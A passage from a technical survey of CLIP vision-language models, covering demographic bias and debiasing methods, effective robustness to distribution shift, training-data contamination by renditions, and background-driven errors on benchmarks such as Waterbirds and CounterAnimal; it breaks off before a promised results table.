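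An accurate average can still mislead about an individual. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a collection are women, as are half of the other people. Gender then multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 1.8 for a woman and 0.2 for a man. A woman and a man in identical uniforms would differ ninefold in their odds, and at CLIP's maximum scale a cosine difference of 0.022 is enough to produce that gap. A classifier that used gender this way would make fewer mistakes overall than one that ignored it, but would concentrate those mistakes on male nurses.

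Much of the disagreement goes away once the user's question is explicit. Gender is legitimate evidence if the user wants the pictures that people would be most likely to caption "nurse", which is the task CLIP is trained for, but it is a spurious cue if the user wants to know which of the people pictured are nurses. A picture of only a face cannot show whether someone is a terrorist. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on larger datasets associate faces with character traits in a more human-like pattern. They think such models may be useful for studying bias, but need significant dataset curation before anyone uses them as general-purpose classifiers.

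### Filtering, rebalancing and removing directions

Filtering out bad pairs before training works on content that someone can define and detect, such as illegal images or slurs, but the remaining pictures can be just as unbalanced. LAION's maintainers withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found the imbalances in age, gender and race in this cleaned version.

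Filters designed to raise accuracy may also increase bias, since Ghate and colleagues found more of it in models trained on data selected that way. One possible explanation, from *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), is that a CLIP model used as a filter may be more likely to keep pairs that fit its own stereotypes. In *FairDeDup* (2024), the usual method of removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M strengthened some biases and weakened others, while a fairness-aware version did better in nearly all cases without losing accuracy.

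Rebalancing the training data changes how often groups appear with particular words, which is the cause that Girrbach and colleagues measured. But developers have to choose the groups and words in advance and then retrain the model. SigLIP 2's results suggest that the benefit doesn't extend far beyond what its developers targeted. Equal numbers may also leave indirect cues in place. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) reports that much of the apparent gender bias on ordinary photographs may come from the backgrounds in which men and women appear.

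The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and edits the vectors. Put the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" into the columns of a matrix $A$. The matrix

$$P=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

then removes from any vector the part that a combination of those captions could produce. A method called Bias Prompts starts from this projection and adjusts it so that "male doctor" and "female doctor" end up close together. It needs no training and no labelled faces. Prompt Array instead learns a few word vectors to put before a caption, chosen so that a second network can't guess a person's group from the scores. SANER trains a small extra layer that keeps a neutral caption equally far from its male and female versions.

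Al Sahili and colleagues compared the three on FairFace in *Data Matters Most*. The table gives their relative gaps for crime labels and the share of all faces given such a label. The OpenCLIP model is the one trained on 400 million pairs.

| Model | Method | Gender gap | Racial gap | Faces with a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | none | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Bias Prompts | 0.11 | 2.95 | 28% |
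| CLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Bias Prompts | 1.09 | 0.98 | 30% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Bias Prompts | 0.12 | 4.31 | 9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Prompt Array | 2.23 | 2.14 | 3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | SANER | 2.84 | 1.85 | 4% |

None of the methods narrowed both gaps in any of these models. Bias Prompts also made crime labels two to three and a half times as common. The gaps don't reflect this increase, since a classifier that labeled everyone a criminal would have a gap of zero. Hamidieh and colleagues likewise found that DebiasCLIP, a model corrected for gender, had the least gender skew and the most racial skew of their four models. They attribute the greater racial skew to the correction, but they compared DebiasCLIP with an original CLIP that used larger image patches, so some of the difference may have existed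 before the correction.

Removing a direction can also lower accuracy. *Balancing the Picture* tested a version of CLIP without the embedding entries most correlated with gender. This version had the lowest gender bias of the models compared, but its ImageNet accuracy was 60.1%, against about 63% for one of the others, an OpenCLIP model. Removing gender information also takes away a distinction that users may want, as in a search for "a female doctor". SANER preserves this distinction by changing only captions that don't mention gender.

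## Robustness to new kinds of image and where it comes from

A classifier that relies on what usually appears alongside a word works only while new pictures follow the same pattern. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose accuracy when pictures of the same categories come from a new source, a change called a distribution shift. Someone who asks for bananas usually wants to include drawn bananas and bananas on a bathroom floor, so these losses are part of the specification gap. In 2021, zero-shot CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier classifiers, which seemed to show that words convey a category better than labelled examples do. Researchers still disagree about how much of this robustness comes from the words.

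### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a new test, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model gets slightly more of the new pictures right, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to argue that a measure of robustness has to account for accuracy on the original test.

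They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers. For the 78 that had no special training for robustness, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The relation is a straight line if each accuracy $x$ is converted to $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Write $\beta(x)$ for the accuracy on the shifted test that this line predicts from an ImageNet accuracy of $x$:

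$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\log\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the ordinary classifiers, separately for each shifted test. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then its accuracy on the shifted pictures minus the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

For example, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). A model that scores 76% on ImageNet should score about 64% on ImageNetV2. The best zero-shot CLIP model scored 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness was about six points. People do about equally well on both sets, so harder pictures don't explain the usual loss.

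Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues found that methods for coping with artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, rarely helped with pictures from new sources. Only training on larger and more varied collections helped on several tests with such pictures, and the gains were small. A model trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. One trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection scored slightly below zero, so a large collection was not enough by itself.

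### How much of CLIP's gain came from the class names

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven datasets whose images differ in distribution from ImageNet's: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. A ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet classifiers, and CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%.

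"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, explains this robustness by arguing that a model can't exploit accidental patterns in ImageNet if it never trained on ImageNet. The paper adds that the model can still exploit any pattern its web training data shares with the test images.

Words also helped more directly, because the researchers could build a new CLIP classifier from each dataset's own class names. The two video datasets have broad categories, such as "person", that aren't among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An ImageNet classifier can only output "person" through its classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, so it has no suitable class for someone in ordinary clothes. Using the new classifiers raised average effective robustness by five points, with most of the gain on the few datasets whose categories fit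 ImageNet's badly. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points, even though its makers had designed it to overlap with ImageNet.

The image encoder stayed the same, so those five points came from changing the category names. The old classifier was set up to detect scuba divers when the user wanted to detect people. Typing the intended category closed part of this specification gap without any new training.

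A prompt can also describe the kind of image. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that a small CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 31.6% with the bare class name to 35.3% with a template naming the image style. On ImageNet-R, the gain was only about one percentage point.

### What fitting to ImageNet's labels does

Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to ImageNet's training labels. It was 9.2 points more accurate on ImageNet than the zero-shot classifier built from class names, a gain they equate with about three years of progress in the field. On the shifted datasets, the probe's average accuracy was slightly lower than the zero-shot classifier's. Its only clear gain was on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure. On the other four sets of still images, it was less accurate than the zero-shot classifier, by 1.9 points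 (ImageNet-A) to 4.7 points (ImageNet-R).

The probe had therefore learned something that mostly helps on images collected the way ImageNet's were. A probe fitted to 16 labelled images per class matched the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on ImageNet. It was less robust than the zero-shot classifier but more robust than the probe fitted to the whole training set. Radford and colleagues did not know whether the fully fitted probe's extra accuracy on ImageNet came from spurious cues.

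Fine-tuning, which adjusts the image encoder as well as the classifier, costs more. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, compared both kinds of fitting with the zero-shot classifier and proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). It averages the parameters $\theta_0$ of the zero-shot model with the parameters $\theta_1$ of the fine-tuned one:

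$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

They recommend $\alpha=0.5$, an equal mix, when you don't know what kind of images the model will classify. Mixing produces a single model that takes no longer to run than the original. The table gives accuracy for the largest CLIP model. Scores on ImageNet-R can be higher than those on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes.

| Test | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, equal mix |
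|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

The averaged model beats both the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned model on every test. This is surprising because averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks normally produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot model and kept the parameters close to their original values, although Wortsman and colleagues say the full explanation is an open problem.

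With a linear probe, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores that the captions and the probe give to each class. When their top classes differ, the one with the larger lead for its top class tends to determine the result. Wortsman and colleagues found that the probe had larger leads on ImageNet and the captions had larger leads on the shifted images, so each tended to determine the result where it was more accurate.

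Developers can't reliably tell from ImageNet accuracy alone which fine-tuned model will do better on shifted images, and WiSE-FT makes this problem less serious. Two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate ended up 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as eight points apart on the shifted tests. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places, the equal mix was between 1.7 and 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model.

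The remedy is less complete for smaller models. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/16 model lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 65.6%, and that WiSE-FT raised it back to 75.1%. On ImageNet-A, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 36.6% and recovered to 47.6%. All three versions scored essentially zero on images with tiny changes designed to fool the model. Effective robustness to new sources and styles evidently does not protect against deliberate attacks on the pixels.

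### Fang's test of five possible causes

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways, so its results alone can't show which difference makes it more robust. Fang and colleagues considered five: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of captions in training, the use of prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss.

They ruled out the number of training images because, in earlier experiments, training on a random subset of a dataset lowered a model's accuracy but kept the model on the same line, so its effective robustness didn't change.

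To test whether captions affect robustness, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The team used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training pictures, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. In 94% of cases, the text contains the name of the picture's class.

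They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same encoder on the pictures and labels. On most of the shifted tests, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, made the new CLIP models more accurate but did not increase their effective robustness.

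This comparison is clean but narrow. The best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the classifier trained on labels. ImageNet's annotators had also chosen every picture as an example of one class, so a caption could add less than it would for a picture from the open web.

A further experiment by Fang and colleagues partly answers that objection, because it used 15 million Flickr pictures that nobody had selected for ImageNet. They took an image encoder trained on these pictures without any text, searched the captions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions matched exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on all 15 million pairs scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness,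 which was higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. The classifier still got its labels from captions, but it needed no text encoder and used only the class name from each caption.

Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred prompt tests on a trained CLIP model, using different templates, random words, alternative class names and between one and 80 captions per class. Some choices raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would have had the same effect, since guessing is equally inaccurate on new and old images. These results don't contradict the five-point gain that Radford and colleagues got from using each dataset's own class names, because they replaced categories that didn't fit, while Fang and colleagues reworded a fixed set.

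The contrastive loss did not account for the robustness either. Several image-only methods that use contrastive or similar training had little or no effective robustness after training on ImageNet.

With the other explanations ruled out, Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of pictures in the training data almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied pictures from the web without paying anyone to sort them into classes. On this account, a user's prompt only selects a category, and how robustly the model recognizes that category already depends on the pictures it was trained on.

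*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found CLIP models more robust than other ImageNet models on six of ten visual factors, which include shape and pattern. An extended version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), compared models trained on LAION with models trained on OpenAI's data and found that neither dataset gave better results on every factor. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that changing the training images changed CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and renditions, which raises the question of whether CLIP's training data already included the styles in these tests.

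### Whether ImageNet is a fair reference

Effective robustness depends on the reference test. ImageNet's test images come from the same source as the training data of a model trained on ImageNet, but from a different source than CLIP's. CLIP's ImageNet score may therefore understate its accuracy on images like those it was trained on, in which case the curve predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted tests.

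*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) accounts for differences in training data by predicting a model's accuracy under distribution shift from several reference tests together. This made the predictions more accurate, and zero-shot CLIP models no longer had better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

The correction doesn't change CLIP's accuracy, so someone who expects to classify sketches should still choose it over another model with the same ImageNet score. But it does weaken the idea that learning from language gives a model a general ability to handle unfamiliar images. The paper also acknowledges that the shifted tests may not be very unfamiliar to models trained on huge datasets.

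### Whether richer captions help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue against Fang and colleagues that the loss and the captions also matter. Their main example is a collection of images in which nearly all the cows stand on grass. Grass always looks much the same, while cows vary in shape and colour, so a classifier trained on labels can learn to use the grass more easily than the cows. Contrastive training also requires the model to distinguish each cow's caption from those of other cows, and the grass doesn't help with that.

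They work this out for a simplified model with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each picture has an animal feature $z_{\text{animal}}$, which varies around $y$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and a background feature $z_{\text{back}}$, which hardly varies. In a share $p$ of the training pictures the background matches the class. After contrastive training, the score for the caption of class $y'$ is approximately

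$$s(y')\approx y'\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{animal}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{back}}\right]$$

so the more the animals vary, the more weight they get. With $\sigma=1$ and $p$ close to 1, the animal counts twice as much as the background. If backgrounds in the test are random, the caption-based classifier gets at least 81% right, where no classifier could exceed 85%. A classifier trained on labels gets at most 67%. On pictures with the wrong background, the figures are 69% and at most 33%.

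The captions have to describe the variation for this to work. If they contain only the word "cow", the $\sigma^2$ term disappears, both features count equally, and accuracy on pictures with the wrong background falls from 69% to 50%. Adding details about the grass to the captions makes almost no difference. Captions for one class can also help with others. If the caption of a wolf photograph mentions a bare tree in the background, the model can learn that trees needn't be green.

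The theory assumes much of what is in doubt in practice. It treats the prompt for "cow" as the exact average of all cows in the real world, with no trace of grass. A real text encoder learns the word from the same captions as everything else, so it can learn to associate "cow" with grass.

The experiments on real pictures are also less conclusive than the mathematics. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of existing encoders, using two caption collections, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Models trained on captions had higher effective robustness than models trained on labels, and lost some of it when the captions were reduced to the label. But the caption-trained models were less accurate on ordinary pictures, so both kinds of model were about equally accurate on the shifted ones. The researchers expect a clearer advantage with more data, but they lacked the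 computing power to test this.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, also found that more descriptive captions help, but with a different kind of robustness. Web collections contain far more pictures of some classes than of others, and they measured how strongly a model's accuracy on a class depends on how common that class is. Using ImageNet-Captions, they built captions from more or less of the available text. More descriptive captions raised overall accuracy and made accuracy on a class depend less on its frequency, but this is little evidence about robustness to sketches or odd angles.

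Part of the benefit did not require language. Each training batch contains only some of the classes, so common classes compete with rare ones less often. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on a random selection of classes at each step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions.

Two controlled comparisons suggest that captions have a small effect on robustness to new kinds of image. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. The CLIP models were consistently slightly more robust, possibly because of their richer captions, but the ordinary classifiers sometimes matched them when a whole style was missing from training. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025)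 compared CLIP with DINO, an image-only method, on identical images and found them about equally robust, though CLIP was about nine points better at telling similar categories apart.

*SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP's performance tends to fall as the share of long, detailed captions in training rises, and that earlier researchers had to search extensively for a good mixture of short and long ones. With a contrastive loss, the model may learn little from the extra detail, for the same reason that it learns little from word order. Adding a simple classification task, in which the model predicts words from the caption, reduced the problem.

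Overall, Fang's conclusion holds up for the large gains of 2021, with a modest extra contribution from captions.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer models score higher on the shifted tests. Tschannen and colleagues found SigLIP 2 ahead of earlier open models on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet as well as on ImageNet. Better scores on all three don't by themselves show higher effective robustness, because a model that improves on ImageNet should improve on the others too. Bolya and colleagues point out that the usual version of ObjectNet is biased because it keeps only categories that overlap with ImageNet's, and they added a test with all of ObjectNet's categories.

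Robustness research still usually tests the original CLIP. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that its ViT-B/16 model had an accuracy of 66.7% on ImageNet and averaged 57.2% across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet pictures with artificial damage, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, it averaged 25.5%. A person who types "dog" means to include dogs in blurred photographs, so CLIP still misclassifies many images that its prompts are meant to cover, despite its success on drawings and new photographs.

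Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP at test time without labels. One of the best, TPS, makes several altered copies of each image, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and shifts the classes' text vectors to make the predictions more certain. It raised average accuracy on the four shifted tests to 63.0%, but reached only 27.4% on corrupted images. The best method for corrupted images, BATCLIP, reached 30.9% but hardly helped on the other tests. Two methods sharply reduced accuracy on corrupted images, to less than 5%. Using more altered copies helped TPS more than adjusting the vectors for longer.

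Changing only an object's colour can mislead CLIP. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* reports that a yellow aubergine moved CLIP's predictions towards other yellow things, such as lemons. Recolouring the pictures in a test set lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 51.3%. Adding typical attributes of each class to the prompts raised accuracy on the recoloured pictures to 55.1%.

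## Training coverage and background cues as limits on that robustness

CLIP does badly on handwritten digits, which are further from what people usually post and caption on the web than a photograph of a vegetable is, even one as odd as a yellow aubergine. Radford and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits from 0 to 9, and it classified 88% of them correctly. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, does better using only the raw pixels.

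Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for pictures that resemble these digits and found almost none. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the old problem of models failing on unfamiliar data. Its approach tries to avoid the problem by assuming that a large and varied enough training set will leave nothing unfamiliar, an assumption they call naive.

CLIP's good results on drawings and paintings have two possible explanations. CLIP may have learned from photographs what a dog looks like, well enough to recognise a drawing of one, or its training data from the web may already have included thousands of captioned drawings of dogs. Which explanation is right matters to someone classifying a kind of picture that is rare on the web, though not to someone sorting ordinary sketches.

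### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-copies in its training data, compared with 35% of those with nothing similar there.

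That is only a correlation, and a sketch that turns up all over the web is probably a clear and typical one. So the researchers deleted the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. For each test picture $t$, they found its highest cosine similarity to any picture in ImageNet's training set $I$, and deleted every web picture $x$ that was closer than that:

$$\cos(t,x)>\max_{z\in I}\cos(t,z)$$

The starting collection combined deduplicated LAION with ImageNet's training images, for a total of about 200 million pairs. A filtering rule then removed web images that were closer to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million pairs.

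Retraining CLIP after deleting pairs from its training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, the same procedure deleted 5.7 million pairs and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Accuracy changed very little on the four tests made up of photographs. An ordinary ImageNet classifier that matched the retrained model's accuracy on ImageNet should score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept most of its lead.

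### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove every sketch. They explained that no available classifier could find them all and that it isn't obvious where the style ends. For example, it's unclear whether a tattoo counts, or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph.

A year later, several of the same researchers attempted it in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand, and used texture to settle doubtful cases. A picture with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition, and one with a mixture of the two as ambiguous. They trained a classifier on part of the LAION labels, with a threshold strict enough that about 98% of the pictures it accepted as natural were natural. It kept 57 million of 200 million pictures.

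The researchers trained the same small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on these pictures and on other selections of equal size. The table's middle column shows the average over five tests on photographs, and the last column shows the average over seven tests on sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images.

| Training data, 57 million pairs | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
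| Natural pictures, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from the training data cuts accuracy on renditions by almost half but barely changes accuracy on photographs. The 22.0% scored on renditions by the model trained only on photographs is somewhat inflated, because the rendition tests contain some stray photographs. With those removed, that model scored 17.8%, and the model trained on a random selection scored 39.6%. The ratio between the two scores was about the same for every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that it would persist in larger models. However, nobody has trained a model on billions of filtered photographs.

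The natural-only model lost robustness only to changes in style. On new photographs, such as those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, it had the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION data. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but had not identified which property of those images mattered. For drawings and paintings, robustness seems to come mainly from having other drawings and paintings in the training data. When the test images are supposed to be of an unfamiliar kind, this problem is called domain contamination.

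This is compatible with the 2023 result, although *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* presents it as a challenge. The researchers ran their new classifier on the data left over from the earlier experiment and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions, compared with 7.9% before the deletions. Deleting a sketch of a beagle because it resembles a test picture leaves less similar sketches of beagles in place, along with sketches of cats, teapots and other subjects. CLIP doesn't need near-copies of the test pictures as long as its training data includes many other images in the same style.

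### Combining a known object with a known style

That explanation assumes that CLIP can combine what it has learned separately. For example, a model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats would have to recognise a sketch of a dog. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tests this with much smaller models, trained mostly on captioned ImageNet photographs. The researchers added pictures from DomainNet, which depicts the same object classes in several styles, and always tested on sketches of those classes.

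| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes on the candidate list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes too | 44.3% |

Training on clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches, so some of the ability carries over to a style absent from training. Surprisingly, the third row shows that adding sketches of some classes made the model slightly worse at sketches of the others. The model probably learned to label every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched, and those classes were among the candidates for the test pictures. When the extra sketches showed classes that weren't on the candidate list, this tendency did no harm and accuracy rose by almost nine points.

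The fourth row resembles the 2023 experiment, where the training data kept a wide range of sketches but lost those closest to the test images. The study suggests that combining known objects with known styles may explain why accuracy held up so well there. The comparison is loose because the 2023 experiment removed individual pictures and left many sketches of the tested classes, which made its test easier.

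A model can also fail almost completely to combine a class and a style that it has seen separately. DomainNet includes "quickdraw" pictures, which are very simple doodles. A model trained with doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from the other classes, even though it had seen those in every other style. The researchers first suspected the captions, half of which named the style. Using only neutral captions brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%. Inside the image encoder, doodles shared fewer of their important neurons with other styles than those styles shared with one another. The network seems to have learned doodles separately from other styles, so what it had learned about a class from photographs and paintings was little help in recognising doodles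 of that class.

### How often a concept appears

Between "seen" and "unseen" there is a long scale. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often a concept occurs in the training data with how well models recognise it. If $f$ is the number of training examples that contain the concept, accuracy follows roughly

$$A\approx a+b\log_{10} f$$

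where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and test. Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points, so going from 100 to 1,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Common categories therefore reach high accuracy on web data fairly cheaply, while a rare one may need more pictures than the web contains.

Rewording the prompt can help when the category is common and only its name is rare. A botanist's Latin name for the daisy probably occurs in far fewer captions than "daisy", so the everyday word is the safer choice. No other wording will help if people seldom photograph the thing at all.

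### Birds on the wrong background

A familiar object in a familiar style can still appear in an unfamiliar place. Waterbirds is a set of test pictures made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them in front of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is a spurious cue. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP without any training on the set:

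| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Each group of birds is classified more accurately on its usual background. If pasting the birds onto backgrounds caused the errors, they would probably be spread more evenly. A model that the researchers trained on only 12 million image-text pairs did far worse, classifying 80.2% of waterbirds correctly on water and 48.1% on land.

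CLIPpy is a proposed fix that changes how the encoder summarises a picture. In CLIP's vision transformer, the class token mixes the bird with the water around it. CLIPpy instead keeps a vector for every patch and takes the largest value of each entry across the patches, so one small region alone can determine an entry. Trained on the same 12 million pairs as the ordinary model, it recognised 76.9% of waterbirds on water and 74.9% on land, and its ImageNet accuracy was within a point of that model's. However, CLIPpy started from encoders already trained on other data and the ordinary model did not, so the new way of combining patches may account for only part of the improvement.

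### CounterAnimal and the objection to it

Images with pasted birds are artificial, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested whether backgrounds also affect CLIP's accuracy on real photographs. Their CounterAnimal dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. One group shows each animal against a common background, such as a polar bear on snow, and the other shows it against a less common one, such as a polar bear on dirt. CLIP models are consistently less accurate on the second group.

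The benchmark's design made such a gap partly inevitable, because its makers used CLIP's own accuracy to divide the pictures. Anything that makes one group harder will widen the gap, whether or not the background is the cause. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested the background's effect by removing it. They used segmentation software to outline the objects in each picture, replaced everything outside one outline with grey, cropped to the remaining object, and gave the result to CLIP.

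Cropping reduced the gap for CLIP's ViT-L/14 from 15.0 points to 8.5. It should have closed the gap completely if backgrounds were the only cause. The remaining gap may exist because the animals in the second group are further away, partly hidden or in awkward poses. The 6.5-point drop isn't a clean measure of the background's effect either, since cropping also enlarges distant animals.

The same treatment, cutting out objects, works well on tests where the background is the difficulty. On ImageNet-D, where objects appear against misleading backgrounds, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 17.6% to 68.0%. However, this method used the correct label to choose among the outlined objects, picking the one that scored highest for that label. When Rubinstein and colleagues instead chose the object by how confident several CLIP models were about it, accuracy was 60.4%. On ImageNet-9, another background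 test, choosing without the label made CLIP slightly less accurate than leaving the picture alone. Objects are now easy to cut out, but choosing the relevant one still requires knowing what the question is about.

### Looking for the source of each error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, went through CLIP's errors one picture at a time. Their method sorts a picture's patches into clusters of similar content, such as the bird, the water and the sky. It then stops the image encoder from drawing on one cluster and measures how much the match with the predicted caption suffers. If the cosine is $s$ for the whole picture and $s_k$ without cluster $k$, the importance of that cluster is

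$$\Delta s_k=s-s_k$$

An error counts as background-driven if the important clusters lie mostly outside the object's outline.

On CounterAnimal, CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the pictures with usual backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. Backgrounds caused 6.2% of the errors in the first group and 7.3% in the second, which is 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures in those groups. Background errors therefore account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Most of the errors were confusions between similar species.

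This probably understates the role of backgrounds, because the method locates only the evidence for the wrong answer. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on dirt "brown bear". The evidence for "brown bear" is in the animal, so the error counts as a confusion between species. But with snow behind the bear, "polar bear" might have scored highest. An unusual background can cause an error just by not providing evidence for the right answer, and testing the picture with the background removed is a better way to detect that. The true effect of backgrounds on CounterAnimal may be between 1.4 and 6.5 points.

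### Changing one thing at a time

To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then varied the size, viewpoint, position and orientation of the objects in the resulting 33,000 pictures, for a total of 396,000.

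New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by an average of 24 points, with almost no change for some classes and a drop of more than 50 points for others. Some of that loss may come from the editing, which can alter the object as well as its surroundings. The table gives results for 6 of the 18 models tested, including the share of errors due to the background.

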